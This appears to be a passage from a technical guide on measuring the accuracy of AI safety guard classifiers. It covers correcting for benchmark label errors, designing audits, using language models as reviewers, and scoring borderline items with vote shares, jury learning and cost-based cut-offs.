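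In the worst case, the guard's 571 hits include all 186 safe items that the raters wrongly marked harmful, and the guard missed all 70 harmful items that the raters missed, so it caught only 385 harmful items. In the best case, the hits include none of the 186 and the guard flagged all 70, so it caught 641. True recall is therefore between 0.55 and 0.92, and true precision is between 0.47 and 0.79.

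The independence formula gives 0.90 and 0.77, which are close to the top of these ranges, so assuming independence gives a favorable estimate of this guard's performance.

An evaluator who knows more about the mistakes can narrow the range. Obradović considers tests with a "tendency to wrongly agree", which are at least as likely to repeat an error in the reference as to avoid it. If this guard had that tendency on both harmful and safe items, its recall would be between 0.55 and 0.73 and its precision between 0.47 and 0.63. The measured precision of 0.70 would then be too high, whereas under independence it was too low. A guard trained on the same raters' labels might behave this way, but an evaluator can't confirm that from the measured figures.

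If the evaluator knows only that *a* is between 0.85 and 0.95 and *b* between 0.01 and 0.03, recall could be anywhere from 0.46 to 1.00 and precision from 0.35 to 0.86. These ranges don't include sampling error. At a base rate of 55%, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.02, the same guard's measured recall and precision would both be 0.88. Its true recall would be between 0.79 and 0.91, and its true precision between 0.87 and 0.99.

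### Correcting with a sample of careful labels

More careful labels can narrow the range, but only if reviewers choose the right items to check. The 2019 review advises against rechecking only the items on which the guard and the labels disagree, which medical researchers call discrepancy analysis, because it gives biased estimates. In the example with independent mistakes, the bias is small. Correcting all 490 disputed labels gives a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.91, close to the true 0.77 and 0.90. But a guard that copies the labels has no disputed items, so rechecking would leave its perfect score unchanged.

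Reviewers avoid this problem if they also check items on which the guard and the labels agree. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method called PPI++ that combines a small set of careful labels with a large set of cheaper ones. In its simplest form, it works like this for precision:

1. The original labels call 70% of the guard's 816 flagged items harmful.
2. Reviewers carefully check a random 100 of the flagged items and find that 74 are harmful. The original labels call 66 of these 100 harmful.
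3. The sample happened to contain fewer items with harmful labels than the full set (66% compared with 70%), so the evaluator adds the difference. Estimated precision is 74% + 4% = 78%.

The full method adds only part of the difference, in the amount that makes the estimate most stable. It works without *a* or *b*, even if the guard and the original raters share mistakes, but it requires a random sample and reviewers who are right. Any mistakes the reviewers share with the original raters stay in the estimate. A sample of 100 also leaves a lot of chance variation. Used alone, the 74% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

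## Auditing the labels

In an audit, reviewers judge some of a test set's items again, more carefully than the original raters did. They can rarely check every item, so the result depends on which ones they see. It also depends on what they know about those items and which policy they apply.

### How to run an audit

This procedure works for any test set that has a guard verdict and a reference label for each item:

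1. Divide the items into hits, false alarms, misses and correct passes, and draw a random sample from each group.
2. Mix the samples together and hide both the guard's verdict and the label from the reviewers.
3. Give the reviewers the dataset's own label policy in writing.
4. Have at least two people judge each item independently, and ask a third to settle conflicts.
5. Let reviewers answer "unsettled" if the policy doesn't decide the case.
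6. Scale each group's results up to its full size before calculating precision and recall.
7. Report the corrected figures with confidence intervals, next to the original figures.

Checking only the false alarms and misses would leave out any mistakes that the guard and the labels share. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned makers of medical tests about this problem in its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. The FDA knew of no valid way to estimate a new test's sensitivity and specificity by resolving only its disagreements with the comparison test, even with a perfect method for resolving them. Test makers also have to recheck at least some cases on which the two tests agree.

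Reviewers need the dataset's own policy because applying a different one can change correct labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit that applied a single safe-or-unsafe verdict to WildGuard's data, which has separate labels for prompt harm, response harm and refusal. Some labels flipped because a model had refused and then given harmful help. Others flipped on dual-use items, where WildGuard's categories and thresholds differed from the audit's. *CourtGuard* concludes that many of the flips weren't annotation mistakes.

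### How many items to check

Take the earlier example of 10,000 items, 7% of them harmful, in which the guard and the labels make independent mistakes. Suppose reviewers check 1,300 items and get these results:

| Group | Items in the test set | Items checked | Found harmful | Estimated harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 571 | 100 | 99 | 565 |
| False alarms | 245 | 100 | 26 | 64 |
| Misses | 245 | 100 | 26 | 64 |
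| Correct passes | 8,939 | 1,000 | 1 | 9 |

The guard flagged 816 items, of which an estimated 629 are harmful, so precision is 0.77. The whole test set has an estimated 702 harmful items, so recall is 0.90. Both match the true values. The sample counts would give a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.82 if they weren't scaled up. The precision would be too low because false alarms make up half of the 200 flagged items in the sample but only 30% of all the guard's flags.

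The precision estimate has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If reviewers had drawn 200 flagged items at random, without separating hits from false alarms, the margin would be about six points. Separating them helps because nearly all the hits are harmful, which leaves little uncertainty about that group.

Recall is harder to estimate because even a tiny error rate among the 8,939 correct passes can add many missed items. Finding one harmful item in a sample of 1,000 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.56%, or 2 to 50 harmful items in the whole group. With uncertainty in the other groups included, recall is between about 0.84 and 0.92. If reviewers had checked only 100 correct passes and found nothing harmful, the group could still contain about 330 harmful items, and recall could be as low as 0.61.

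These intervals for correct passes use the Wilson score method, which works well for very small rates. The usual plus-or-minus formula would give a lower limit below zero for one harmful item in 1,000.

"Unsettled" verdicts add a second kind of range. For medical tests with unclear results, the FDA suggests calculating performance twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative. If reviewers had marked another 10 of the 100 false alarms "unsettled", precision would be 0.77 counting those 10 as safe and 0.80 counting them as harmful.

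Most developers have the time for an audit of this size. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had students relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, WildGuard's dataset. The students took a median of 57 seconds per prompt, including writing a sentence about what the user wanted. At that pace, two reviewers judging 1,300 items each would need about 41 hours in total. Settling conflicts would add to that, and so would judging long conversations.

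Developers can save some effort by sampling more heavily from the correct passes that the guard scored as close to harmful. Each item then needs a weight that reflects its chance of selection. Low-scoring items still need checking, because a guard can give a disguised harmful request a low score.

### HaloGuard's review of its own failures

In July 2026, Astroware AI reported an audit of its own guard in *HaloGuard 1.0*. Reviewers judged 1,420 failures from two rounds of English benchmark tests. They applied Astroware's own label policy, which the company calls a constitution, and reached three kinds of verdict:

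- In 731 cases (51.5%), they judged the benchmark label wrong.
- In 648 cases (45.6%), they judged the guard wrong.
- In 41 cases (2.9%), they found the prompt ambiguous and left the failure in place.

The reviewers blamed the label for 77% of the misses but only 3% of the false alarms. Given the totals, these percentages imply that they reviewed about 930 misses and 490 false alarms. So about 715 of the 731 labels they rejected had marked prompts as harmful that the reviewers considered safe.

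Astroware then recalculated the scores with the new labels. For the 0.8-billion-parameter model, F1 rose from 0.909 to 0.953, and the share of harmful prompts it missed fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, F1 rose from 0.921 to 0.959. Astroware published both sets of figures. It also accepted that almost all the false alarms were real mistakes by the guard, so the reviewers weren't simply agreeing with the guard's output.

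The biggest problem with the audit is that it judges ToxicChat's labels by a different policy. The rejected labels include harmful labels on requests for a joke about men and for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". These may be errors under Astroware's constitution, but ToxicChat's policy covers sexism and offensive language, so its raters could have had good reason to call such prompts toxic. The constitution covers only requests for harmful help. Astroware says HaloGuard gives a plain insult a score near zero because the insult doesn't ask the model for anything. Astroware left out the RTP-LX benchmark for this reason but kept ToxicChat. When HaloGuard passes an insult from ToxicChat, a reviewer applying the constitution would call the label wrong, even though it follows ToxicChat's policy.

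Some of the corrected figures are also hard to reproduce. Reviewers checked 74% of the misses in the later round. If 77% of those labels were wrong, the smaller model's miss rate should fall to about 4.3%, not the reported 3.1%. The gap may exist because the later round had a higher share of wrong labels than the earlier one, or because the figures are averaged over several benchmarks.

The smaller model's false-alarm rate also fell, from 4.3% to 3.2%. Astroware attributes this mainly to the extra safe prompts created by relabelling misses. For this to explain the drop, the number of safe prompts would have to rise by about 30%. But the guard had missed only 9.5% of the harmful prompts, so relabelling every miss would add enough only if harmful prompts outnumbered safe ones by more than three to one. Safe prompts were probably in the majority, judging by the numbers of misses and false alarms.

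### What reviewing only failures hides

Suppose a guard and the labels are both wrong about the same 30 of 1,000 items. The guard alone is wrong about another 20, and the labels alone are wrong about a different 20:

| | Guard right | Guard wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 930 | 20 |
| Label wrong | 20 | 30 |

The guard is wrong about 50 of the 1,000 items, so its true accuracy is 95%. It agrees with the labels on 960 items, so its measured accuracy is 96%. If reviewers check the 40 disagreements and correct the 20 wrong labels among them, measured accuracy rises to 98%. This is further from the true accuracy because the reviewers did not check the 30 items on which the guard and the label were both wrong. A random sample of 200 of the 960 agreements would contain about six of those 30 items.

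Astroware calls its corrected figures "a conservative lower bound" because reviewers didn't reach every failure and left ambiguous cases as failures. Both lower the corrected F1, but mistakes shared by the guard and the benchmarks raise it, and Astroware didn't measure those. If about 8.5% of the prompts that both call harmful were actually safe, the smaller model's F1 would fall from 0.953 back to 0.909. Harmful prompts that both call safe would lower it further. The true F1 could therefore be above or below 0.953.

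The raters and HaloGuard may make some of the same mistakes. Astroware argues that benchmark raters systematically call harmless prompts harmful, and HaloGuard probably flags some of those prompts too. Each of these would count as a true positive, so the reviewers would never see it.

According to the FDA, using a reliable method to check the cases where two tests disagree can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. The labels were wrong in 731 of HaloGuard's disputed cases and the guard was wrong in 648, which slightly favors the guard under Astroware's policy. But in the later round, reviewers checked 74% of the misses and only 63% of the false alarms. If both rounds are adjusted for that difference, the guard and the labels are wrong about equally often.

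Disagreements are still worth investigating, because they reveal unclear rules and provide examples for training. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, shows how to report them. The researchers retested samples on which the new test and the comparison method disagreed and published the results, but left the sensitivity and specificity figures unchanged.

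### Relabelling WildGuardMix

In a study published in June 2026, Ferrao and colleagues found labelling errors in both directions. Six students labelled 1,275 prompts using a summary of WildGuard's harm categories, without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the originals for 72.5% of the prompts. Another 15.2% went from safe to harmful, and 12.3% went from harmful to safe.

The three percentages add up to 100, so each must be a share of all the prompts, although the paper's wording could suggest that 15.2% of the *safe* labels changed. If half the prompts originally had safe labels, the students changed about 30% of the safe labels and 25% of the harmful ones.

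These percentages don't apply to WildGuardMix as a whole, because Ferrao and colleagues chose difficult prompts. They trained three small classifiers on 10% of the dataset, used them to score the rest, and kept only prompts with an average predicted chance of harm between 35% and 65%. About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial, meaning they were written to get around a model's safeguards. The share among items that a typical developer would need to check is unknown but probably smaller.

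Many of the changes may also reflect ordinary disagreement between raters. Only 225 prompts had more than one rater, so for most of the others a single student's opinion decided whether the label changed. Kappa on those 225 prompts was 0.55, which means two students would disagree on roughly 22% of prompts if about half were labeled harmful. The students disagreed with the original labels on 27.5% of prompts, only about five points more.

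Some disagreement could come from how the researchers divided the work. They split the range from 35% to 65% into six parts and gave each student one part. If one student was unusually strict, prompts in that student's part of the range would look more harmful than the rest. Assigning prompts at random would have avoided this.

Ferrao and colleagues tested the new labels by training the same model on each set. The model averaged an F1 of 0.800 on samples from ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0 when trained on the original labels, and 0.811 when trained on the students' labels. This slightly favors the new labels, but the two test datasets have label errors and policies of their own.

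### Why the two audits point in different directions

When Astroware's reviewers changed a label, they almost always changed it from harmful to safe. Ferrao and colleagues' students made slightly more changes the other way, relabeling about 194 prompts as harmful and 157 as safe. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 20 if changes in both directions were equally likely.

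The choice of prompts probably explains part of the contrast. Astroware could find a wrong safe label only if HaloGuard had flagged the prompt. If the raters and the guard both classified a harmful request hidden in a story as safe, it counted as a correct pass and nobody reviewed it. Ferrao and colleagues selected prompts without requiring a disagreement, so their students could find such cases. The students changed 18.7% of adversarial prompts from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others.

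The policies differed too. Astroware's constitution is narrower than some benchmark policies, at least on offensive language, so applying it would change harmful labels to safe ones. The students used WildGuard's own categories, so their label changes are less likely to result from a different policy.

*GLiGuard* (2026) reports a manual check of some of its guard's errors on five benchmarks. Its developers thought a notable portion of the false alarms had debatable safe labels, whereas Astroware rejected only 3% of the safe labels on false alarms. *GLiGuard* gives no percentage to compare with that figure, and its developers were also judging their own guard. Neither Astroware's 77% nor Ferrao and colleagues' 15.2% is a safe estimate of the error rate in another dataset.

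### Using language models as reviewers

Language models can relabel a whole dataset cheaply. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, used them to build GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations drawn mostly from Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, ToxicChat and BeaverTails. Three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic labeled each conversation using a new set of 15 harm categories. The team accepted the labels for the 20,133 conversations where all three models gave the same verdict and categories, and human reviewers decided the other 12,327.

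Sending only the difficult cases to people is a sensible use of their time, but like reviewing only a guard's failures, it misses wrong labels in the cases people don't see. Three models can agree on a wrong label, and using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their mistakes are independent. A human check of a few hundred of the 20,133 agreed labels would show how often the models agree on a wrong label. Even an accurate GuardZoo label wouldn't prove the original label wrong, because GuardZoo uses new categories.

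*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used three automated judges, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, to assess five language models' responses to harmful questions, some asked with supporting documents. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, but 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. Given the judges' flag rates, the lower kappas imply that those pairs disagreed on about 14–16% of responses. Scoring either judge in those pairs against the other would give an F1 below 0.6.

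Most of these differences don't show in their overall flag rates. Llama Guard flagged 14% of responses, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. But ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the responses about fraud and scams, compared with 15% for Llama Guard and 16% for WildGuard. ShieldGemma has no category for fraud, so it was probably following its policy.

The judges also made some of the same mistakes. The researchers read responses that contained the harmful answer but that a majority of the judges had passed, and found some that probably should have failed. Many of these described historical events or nonviolent crimes. In others, the model gave detailed instructions after saying they were for educational purposes only.

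Models were more reliable on narrower questions in the same study. Their kappa with human raters was at least 0.90 for judging whether a response matched a reference answer, and 0.71–0.73 for sorting responses into types of refusal and compliance. GPT-4 likewise matched WildGuard's human raters more often on refusal than on response harm.

*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared five language models with 112 people who had rated all the conversations in DICES-350. GPT-4's ratings had the highest correlation of the five, 0.59, with the share of raters who called each conversation unsafe. The median person's correlation was 0.51, so GPT-4 predicted the group's view better than most individuals did. The average rating of three randomly chosen people was a better predictor than GPT-4, with a correlation of 0.72.

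GPT-4's disagreements with the majority also followed patterns. It accepted 27 conversations that most raters called unsafe, and in 17 of them a chatbot had given bland advice on a subject such as health or relationships. It rejected 21 that most raters accepted, usually because the chatbot had made a biased remark or failed to object to a hateful one. Adding raters wouldn't remove differences like these, because the average ratings from two random halves of the raters already had a correlation of 0.95.

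Movva and colleagues then divided the raters into ten groups by race and gender to test whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups than with others. They found no clear difference, but the study was too small to rule one out. For example, a random group of raters the same size as the group of Latina women could have had a correlation with GPT-4 anywhere from 0.44 to 0.64. Agreement also varied widely within groups, so race and gender explained little of the variation.

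The researchers also asked GPT-4 to predict whether white raters or raters from another racial group would find a conversation more unsafe. Its predictions had almost no correlation with the actual differences. Newer models may do better, but a developer can't assume that a model's prediction of a group's opinion can replace asking people from that group.

A model reviewer therefore needs its own audit. Ferrao and colleagues checked one on a different task, judging whether a description of a user's intent was accurate. An expert and a second person each judged 100 examples without seeing the model's verdicts or each other's. The model agreed with the expert on whether to reject a description 74% of the time, and the second person did so 80% of the time. The same comparison would work for harm labels, provided the sample includes items on which the model agrees with the original label. Developers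 should also avoid using the model that produced the labels, since it would probably repeat its own mistakes.

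## Scoring a guard on borderline items

A borderline item is one that careful raters who know the policy still label differently. To calculate precision and recall, evaluators usually have to label these items harmful or harmless anyway, and those choices can change a guard's score by ten points or more.

### Aegis's "Needs Caution" label

Aegis raters could choose "Needs Caution" when they weren't sure whether a text was toxic, or when they didn't have enough context to tell. Ghosh and colleagues added the label to avoid calling ambiguous text unsafe and blocking the user. A developer can later treat texts with this label as unsafe to get a defensive guard, or as safe to get a permissive one. It was the most common label after "Safe", with 3,461 of about 26,000 labels.

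The "Needs Caution" label doesn't match borderline items exactly. Three raters can all choose it, or they can split between "Safe" and "Violence" without anyone choosing it. The policy given to the guards also puts text that is "unethical or immoral in general" under "Needs Caution", which sounds more like a harm category than an expression of doubt.

The Aegis test set has 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 marked Needs Caution. Suppose a guard is right about all 1,051 clear items. Its F1 then depends on what it does with the other 148 and on how the evaluator counts them:

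| What the guard does with the 148 | F1 if they count as unsafe | F1 if they count as safe | F1 if left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags all of them | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Flags half of them | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Flags none of them | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For example, if the 148 borderline items count as safe, a guard that flags all of them has 639 hits, no misses and 148 false alarms. Its F1 is 2 × 639 / (2 × 639 + 148) = 0.90.

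### Which reading the Aegis test used

Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama Guard on 11,000 Aegis examples. They trained the Defensive version to treat the Needs Caution label as unsafe and the Permissive version to treat it as safe. On the Aegis test set, the Defensive version had an F1 of 0.85 and the Permissive version had an F1 of 0.76.

Both had an AUPRC of 0.941. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every possible cut-off. It measures how well a guard's scores rank harmful items above harmless ones, regardless of the cut-off chosen. The two versions ranked the items equally well, so the nine-point gap in F1 comes from their different cut-offs. The original Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.930 but an F1 of only 0.62, so most of its gain from the extra training came from a better cut-off for this test set.

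The description of the test doesn't specify how the 148 items were counted. They most likely counted as unsafe, for three reasons:

- Defensive won on this test set but lost to Permissive on the two outside ones, by 0.68 to 0.77 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 0.64 to 0.68 on ToxicChat. Permissive isn't simply the worse guard.
- If the items counted as safe and Defensive flagged them all, as its training encouraged, an F1 of 0.85 would leave room for only about 60 to 80 mistakes on the 1,051 clear items. That would be remarkably few for a dataset whose raters agreed about 74% of the time.
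- In a separate jailbreak test, Ghosh and colleagues treated an output of "Needs Caution" in the same way as "unsafe".

This isn't proof, because Permissive could also have scored lower by missing clearly unsafe items, and Defensive may have flagged only some of the 148. Anyone comparing a new guard with the 0.85 should calculate the new guard's F1 under both readings.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" tier

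The name of Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict suggests content that people disagree about, but the Qwen Team didn't build the tier from raters' votes. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, they had noticed that doubling the share of safe training examples made a guard more permissive, so that it changed its verdict on some borderline items. They used this effect to find such items:

1. They split the training data into two halves.
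2. On each half, they trained one model that leaned towards "unsafe" and another that leaned towards "safe", by changing the mix of examples.
3. Both models labelled the half they hadn't trained on.
4. Items on which the two models gave conflicting labels became "controversial".

The tier therefore marks items whose label depends on how strict a model is. People probably disagree about many of these items too, but the report doesn't test that.

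These are some of the 8-billion-parameter version's scores in strict mode (controversial counts as unsafe) and loose mode (controversial counts as safe):

| Test set | Strict F1 | Loose F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, prompts | 0.914 | 0.760 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 0.889 | 0.856 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 0.689 | 0.828 |
| OpenAI moderation dataset, prompts | 0.688 | 0.813 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, responses | 0.705 | 0.642 |
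| BeaverTails, responses | 0.866 | 0.855 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | 0.789 | 0.773 |

These scores also give information about the labels. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of harmful labels plus the total number of flags. Suppose a guard starts flagging *n* more items, and the dataset labels a share *q* of them harmful. This adds 2*qn* to the top of the fraction and *n* to the bottom, so the new F1 lies between the old F1 and 2*q*.

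On Aegis, flagging the controversial prompts raised F1 to 0.914, so 2*q* is above 0.914 and more than 45% of those prompts have harmful labels. On ToxicChat, flagging them lowered F1 to 0.689, so fewer than 35% have harmful labels. The share is also below 35% on OpenAI's dataset. The prompts differ between datasets, so ToxicChat's controversial prompts may be milder. But the result fits the Qwen Team's explanation that Aegis has a stricter policy.

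The choice of mode usually matters less for responses than for prompts. This version's two scores differ by less than two points on every English response test set except PKU-SafeRLHF, but by about five points on two of the four Chinese sets. The Qwen Team suggest that borderline prompts are labelled safe in some datasets because the model may still answer safely, and unsafe in others to stop the risk at the prompt. That difference matters less once there is a response to read.

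The tier doesn't make the guard more accurate on prompts if a developer has to use one mode everywhere. The Qwen Team trained a 4-billion-parameter version with and without it. Averaged over seven prompt test sets, F1 was 0.858 without the tier, 0.856 with it in strict mode and 0.851 in loose mode. It rose to 0.894 only when the team used the better mode for each test set. Doing the same for the 8-billion version raises its average from 0.86 in either mode to 0.90, which is the average the report gives. PolyGuard-Qwen, a rival guard with only one mode, averages 0.87.

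A developer can still benefit from the tier by picking the mode that suits their policy, as long as they have some labels made under that policy. But strict and loose averages are fairer for comparing guards than an average of the best modes.

### Scoring clear and split items separately

If a dataset includes individual votes, an evaluator can avoid forcing a label on contested items by reporting separate scores for unanimous and split ones. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, did this for 12 general language models on 10,753 tweets. Five trained raters had judged whether each tweet was offensive. They were unanimous on 42% of the tweets, split four to one on 29% and split three to two on 28%. GPT-4o had the highest overall accuracy:

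| Raters' votes | GPT-4o's accuracy | GPT-4o's F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 94% | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Four to one | 81% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Three to two | 60% | 0.57 | 0.62 |

GPT-4o matched the majority label on split tweets about as often as the individual raters did. When five raters split three to two, 60% of them match the majority, and when they split four to one, 80% do. GPT-4o's lower accuracy on these tweets therefore doesn't show that it judges them worse than a person would, although Lu and colleagues interpret the drop as an inability to resolve subjective cases.

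F1 is hard to compare across the rows because the majority called 19% of the unanimous tweets offensive but 45% of the three-to-two ones. That's why flagging every tweet gets a higher F1 than GPT-4o in the last row, even though it is right only 45% of the time. A report that separates the groups should give the base rate for each.

The breakdown did show that the models leaned toward calling borderline tweets offensive, which an overall score would hide. On tweets that the raters had narrowly judged not offensive, the models' accuracy was about 46%, so they called more than half of them offensive. A filter that behaved this way would remove a lot of speech that most raters would allow. These were general models judging tweets, so a guard judging chatbot responses might lean differently.

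One drawback of scoring clear and borderline items separately is that, with only three raters, a unanimous vote is weak evidence that an item is clear. If 70% of all possible raters would call an item harmful, three randomly chosen raters will be unanimous 37% of the time. With five raters, this falls to 17%.

A guard usually scores highest on unanimous items, but publishing only that score can leave out most of a dataset. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 85% of the comments drew some form of disagreement.

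### Scoring against vote shares

An evaluator can also compare the guard's score with the vote share, the fraction of raters who called the item harmful. If four of ten raters call the paracetamol response from earlier harmful, its vote share is 0.4, and the squared error for a guard's score *s* is (*s* − 0.4)². The squared error is 0 for a score of 0.4, 0.09 for a score of 0.1 and 0.25 for a score of 0.9. The evaluator averages the squared errors over all items, and a lower average is better.

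Lu and colleagues asked each model about each tweet five times, increasing the randomness of its output each time. They used the share of "offensive" answers as the model's score. GPT-4o's average squared error was 0.05 on tweets whose raters all agreed and 0.19 on tweets whose raters split three to two.

When raters split three to two on a tweet, the vote share is 0.4 or 0.6, so a score of 0.5 on every such tweet would have had an error of just 0.01. A model as accurate as GPT-4o but always certain would have had an error of 0.24. GPT-4o's error was much closer to 0.24, which supports Lu and colleagues' conclusion that it is overconfident on split items. Its accuracy alone doesn't show this.

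A model's accuracy against majority labels can improve while its vote-share error gets worse. When the researchers added unanimous and four-to-one examples to GPT-4o's instructions, its accuracy on three-to-two test tweets rose from 61% to 64%, but its squared error also rose, from 0.192 to 0.203.

Small panels make vote shares noisy. If a share *p* of all possible raters would call an item harmful and *n* of them, chosen at random, vote, the expected squared error between a guard's score *s* and the vote share is (*s* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The second term remains even when *s* equals *p*. At *p* = 0.4 it is 0.08 with three raters, 0.024 with ten and 0.0024 with 100. Guards' errors are therefore comparable only if the guards are tested on the same votes.

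A guard's score may also not be intended to estimate a vote share. If half the raters forgot a clear rule, a guard that applied it confidently and correctly would have a large error when measured against the vote share. Vote shares make the most sense as a target when the policy leaves the question open.

### Estimating each rater's stable view

Some split votes come from raters' slips, which a vote share counts as much as real disagreement. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) try to remove these slips before scoring by estimating each rater's primary label, the one that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times.

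Their method needs some items that the same person has labelled twice. If a rater departs from their primary label with probability *f*, their two answers differ with probability *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives:

*f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

Few raters label any item twice, so the researchers group items by how evenly the votes split and estimate one *f* for each group. If a share *v* of raters called an item harmful, they estimate that the share whose stable view is "harmful" is (*v* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*), and set negative results to zero.

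Suppose six of ten raters call a comment toxic. In the dataset the researchers used, raters changed their answer 29.1% of the time on comments with a similar split, so the estimated slip rate *f* is 0.176. The stable share is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) = 0.65. Removing the estimated slips raises the majority from 60% to about 65%, but about a third of the raters still disagree with it.

The evaluator then scores the classifier against individual stable views instead of one label per item. Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, each with four to ten raters. They tested a classifier popular with entrants in a public competition, and an "oracle" that always gives the majority label:

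| | Precision | Recall | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, majority labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oracle, stable views | 0.774 | 0.494 | 0.734 |
| Real classifier, majority labels | 0.527 | 0.827 | 0.973 |
| Real classifier, stable views | 0.514 | 0.499 | 0.726 |

ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. The classifier's ROC AUC drops from 0.973 to 0.726. The oracle falls even further, so most of that drop reflects disagreement in the dataset. The oracle's recall of 0.494 means that about half of all stable "toxic" views were about comments that most raters considered non-toxic, so any single label for those comments would contradict some raters.

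The oracle's accuracy is the highest any classifier could reach. Gordon and colleagues say the same of its other scores, but this doesn't hold for recall or F1. The real classifier's recall is already slightly higher than the oracle's, and a classifier that flagged everything would have a recall of 1. The oracle follows the majority view on each comment, and its precision and recall give an F1 of 0.60. By the rule used above for Qwen3Guard, flagging more comments would raise that F1 if over 30% of the views on them are "toxic".

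The adjustment depends on how evaluators estimate *f*. For datasets without repeated labels, the researchers suggest a model that predicts each rater's votes from those of similar raters. On the Jigsaw data, this raised the oracle's recall from 0.494 to 0.623. They also tested the method on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, using each person's most frequent answer as the reference. It moved measured accuracy 27% of the way towards the reference value and ROC AUC 36% of the way, so a lot of error remained.

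The method also can't remove a mistake that a rater makes consistently, such as always judging the user's question when the policy requires judging the response. An evaluator would need to correct such errors in a guard dataset before using the method. The guard datasets described earlier would also need repeated labels, or at least published votes with rater identities.

### Choosing whose votes count

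All the methods so far give each rater's vote the same weight, so the result depends on who happened to take part. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make that choice explicit. A developer fills the 12 seats of a jury by specifying characteristics, such as six women and six men. The system then works as follows:

1. A model trained on the individual labels predicts how each rater in the dataset would judge a new comment.
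2. The system draws many juries at random that fit the developer's specification.
3. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

The researchers trained the jury learning model on 107,620 comments, each scored by five raters from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everyone. The standard classifier was much less accurate for some groups than others, with an error of 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. The jury learning model's errors for the same groups were 0.62 and 0.65.

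They also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-white members, and using them changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of raters can therefore change the verdicts, but there was no independent standard to show whether the new verdicts were better.

An evaluator with enough real votes can use the same idea without predictions. Suppose four of the ten raters who judged the paracetamol response have lost someone to an overdose. Three of those four call it harmful, and one of the other six does. If each group gets half of a 12-seat jury, the expected number of "harmful" votes is 6 × 3/4 + 6 × 1/6 = 5.5, and the response passes. If the bereaved raters get nine seats, the expected number rises to 7.25 and the reference label becomes "harmful".

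That flexibility is also the main risk, because an evaluator could try different juries until a guard scores well. Fixing the jury before seeing any scores would prevent this. The method also requires personal information about raters, which many datasets don't collect. It needs enough people in each group too, since in the example one person changing their mind would change a quarter of the bereaved group's votes. Still, a plain majority vote isn't neutral either. The standard classifier in the study effectively used a jury that was 74% white, although nobody had chosen that makeup.

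### Choosing the cut-off after measuring

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues object to scoring by vote shares because a filter has to either block a response or let it through. A model could predict every vote share perfectly and still make decisions that many users reject. On the paracetamol response, blocking would go against six of the ten raters and allowing it would go against four.

Someone has to score the guard's final decisions, but the reference labels don't have to contain those decisions. Two companies may want different decisions on the same response, and a label that forces a choice between harmful and safe suits only one of them.

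If the evaluator keeps the vote share, each company can set its own cut-off. Suppose that passing a harmful item causes a loss of *M*, blocking a harmless one causes a loss of *B*, and the vote share *v* is the chance that the item is harmful. Passing the item then has an expected loss of *vM* and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − *v*)*B*, so blocking is better when *v* is above *B* / (*B* + *M*). A company running a service for teenagers might consider a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a cut-off of 0.2. A company running a reference tool for nurses might consider a false alarm four times as bad as a miss, which gives a cut-off of 0.8. With a vote share of 0.4, the teenagers' service would block the paracetamol response and the nurses' tool would allow it. Treating a vote share as a probability is a simplification, especially when people disagree about values rather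 than facts, but using a majority label sets the cut-off at 0.5 without justification.

Some systems can do more than allow or block a request. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes guards as helping to decide whether to allow, block, log, route or escalate it. Ghosh and colleagues suggest attaching a caution to borderline content in some cases instead of blocking it. Sending items to human reviewers is only practical if there aren't too many items to review. Needs Caution items make up 12% of the Aegis test set.

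After choosing a cut-off, a developer should report its precision and recall on items that were not used to choose it. Otherwise the scores will be too high, particularly if the sample was small and the developer tried many cut-offs. For a dataset like Aegis, which has an "ambiguous" label but may not come with usable individual votes, the evaluator can at least publish F1 both with ambiguous items counted as harmful and with them counted as safe.

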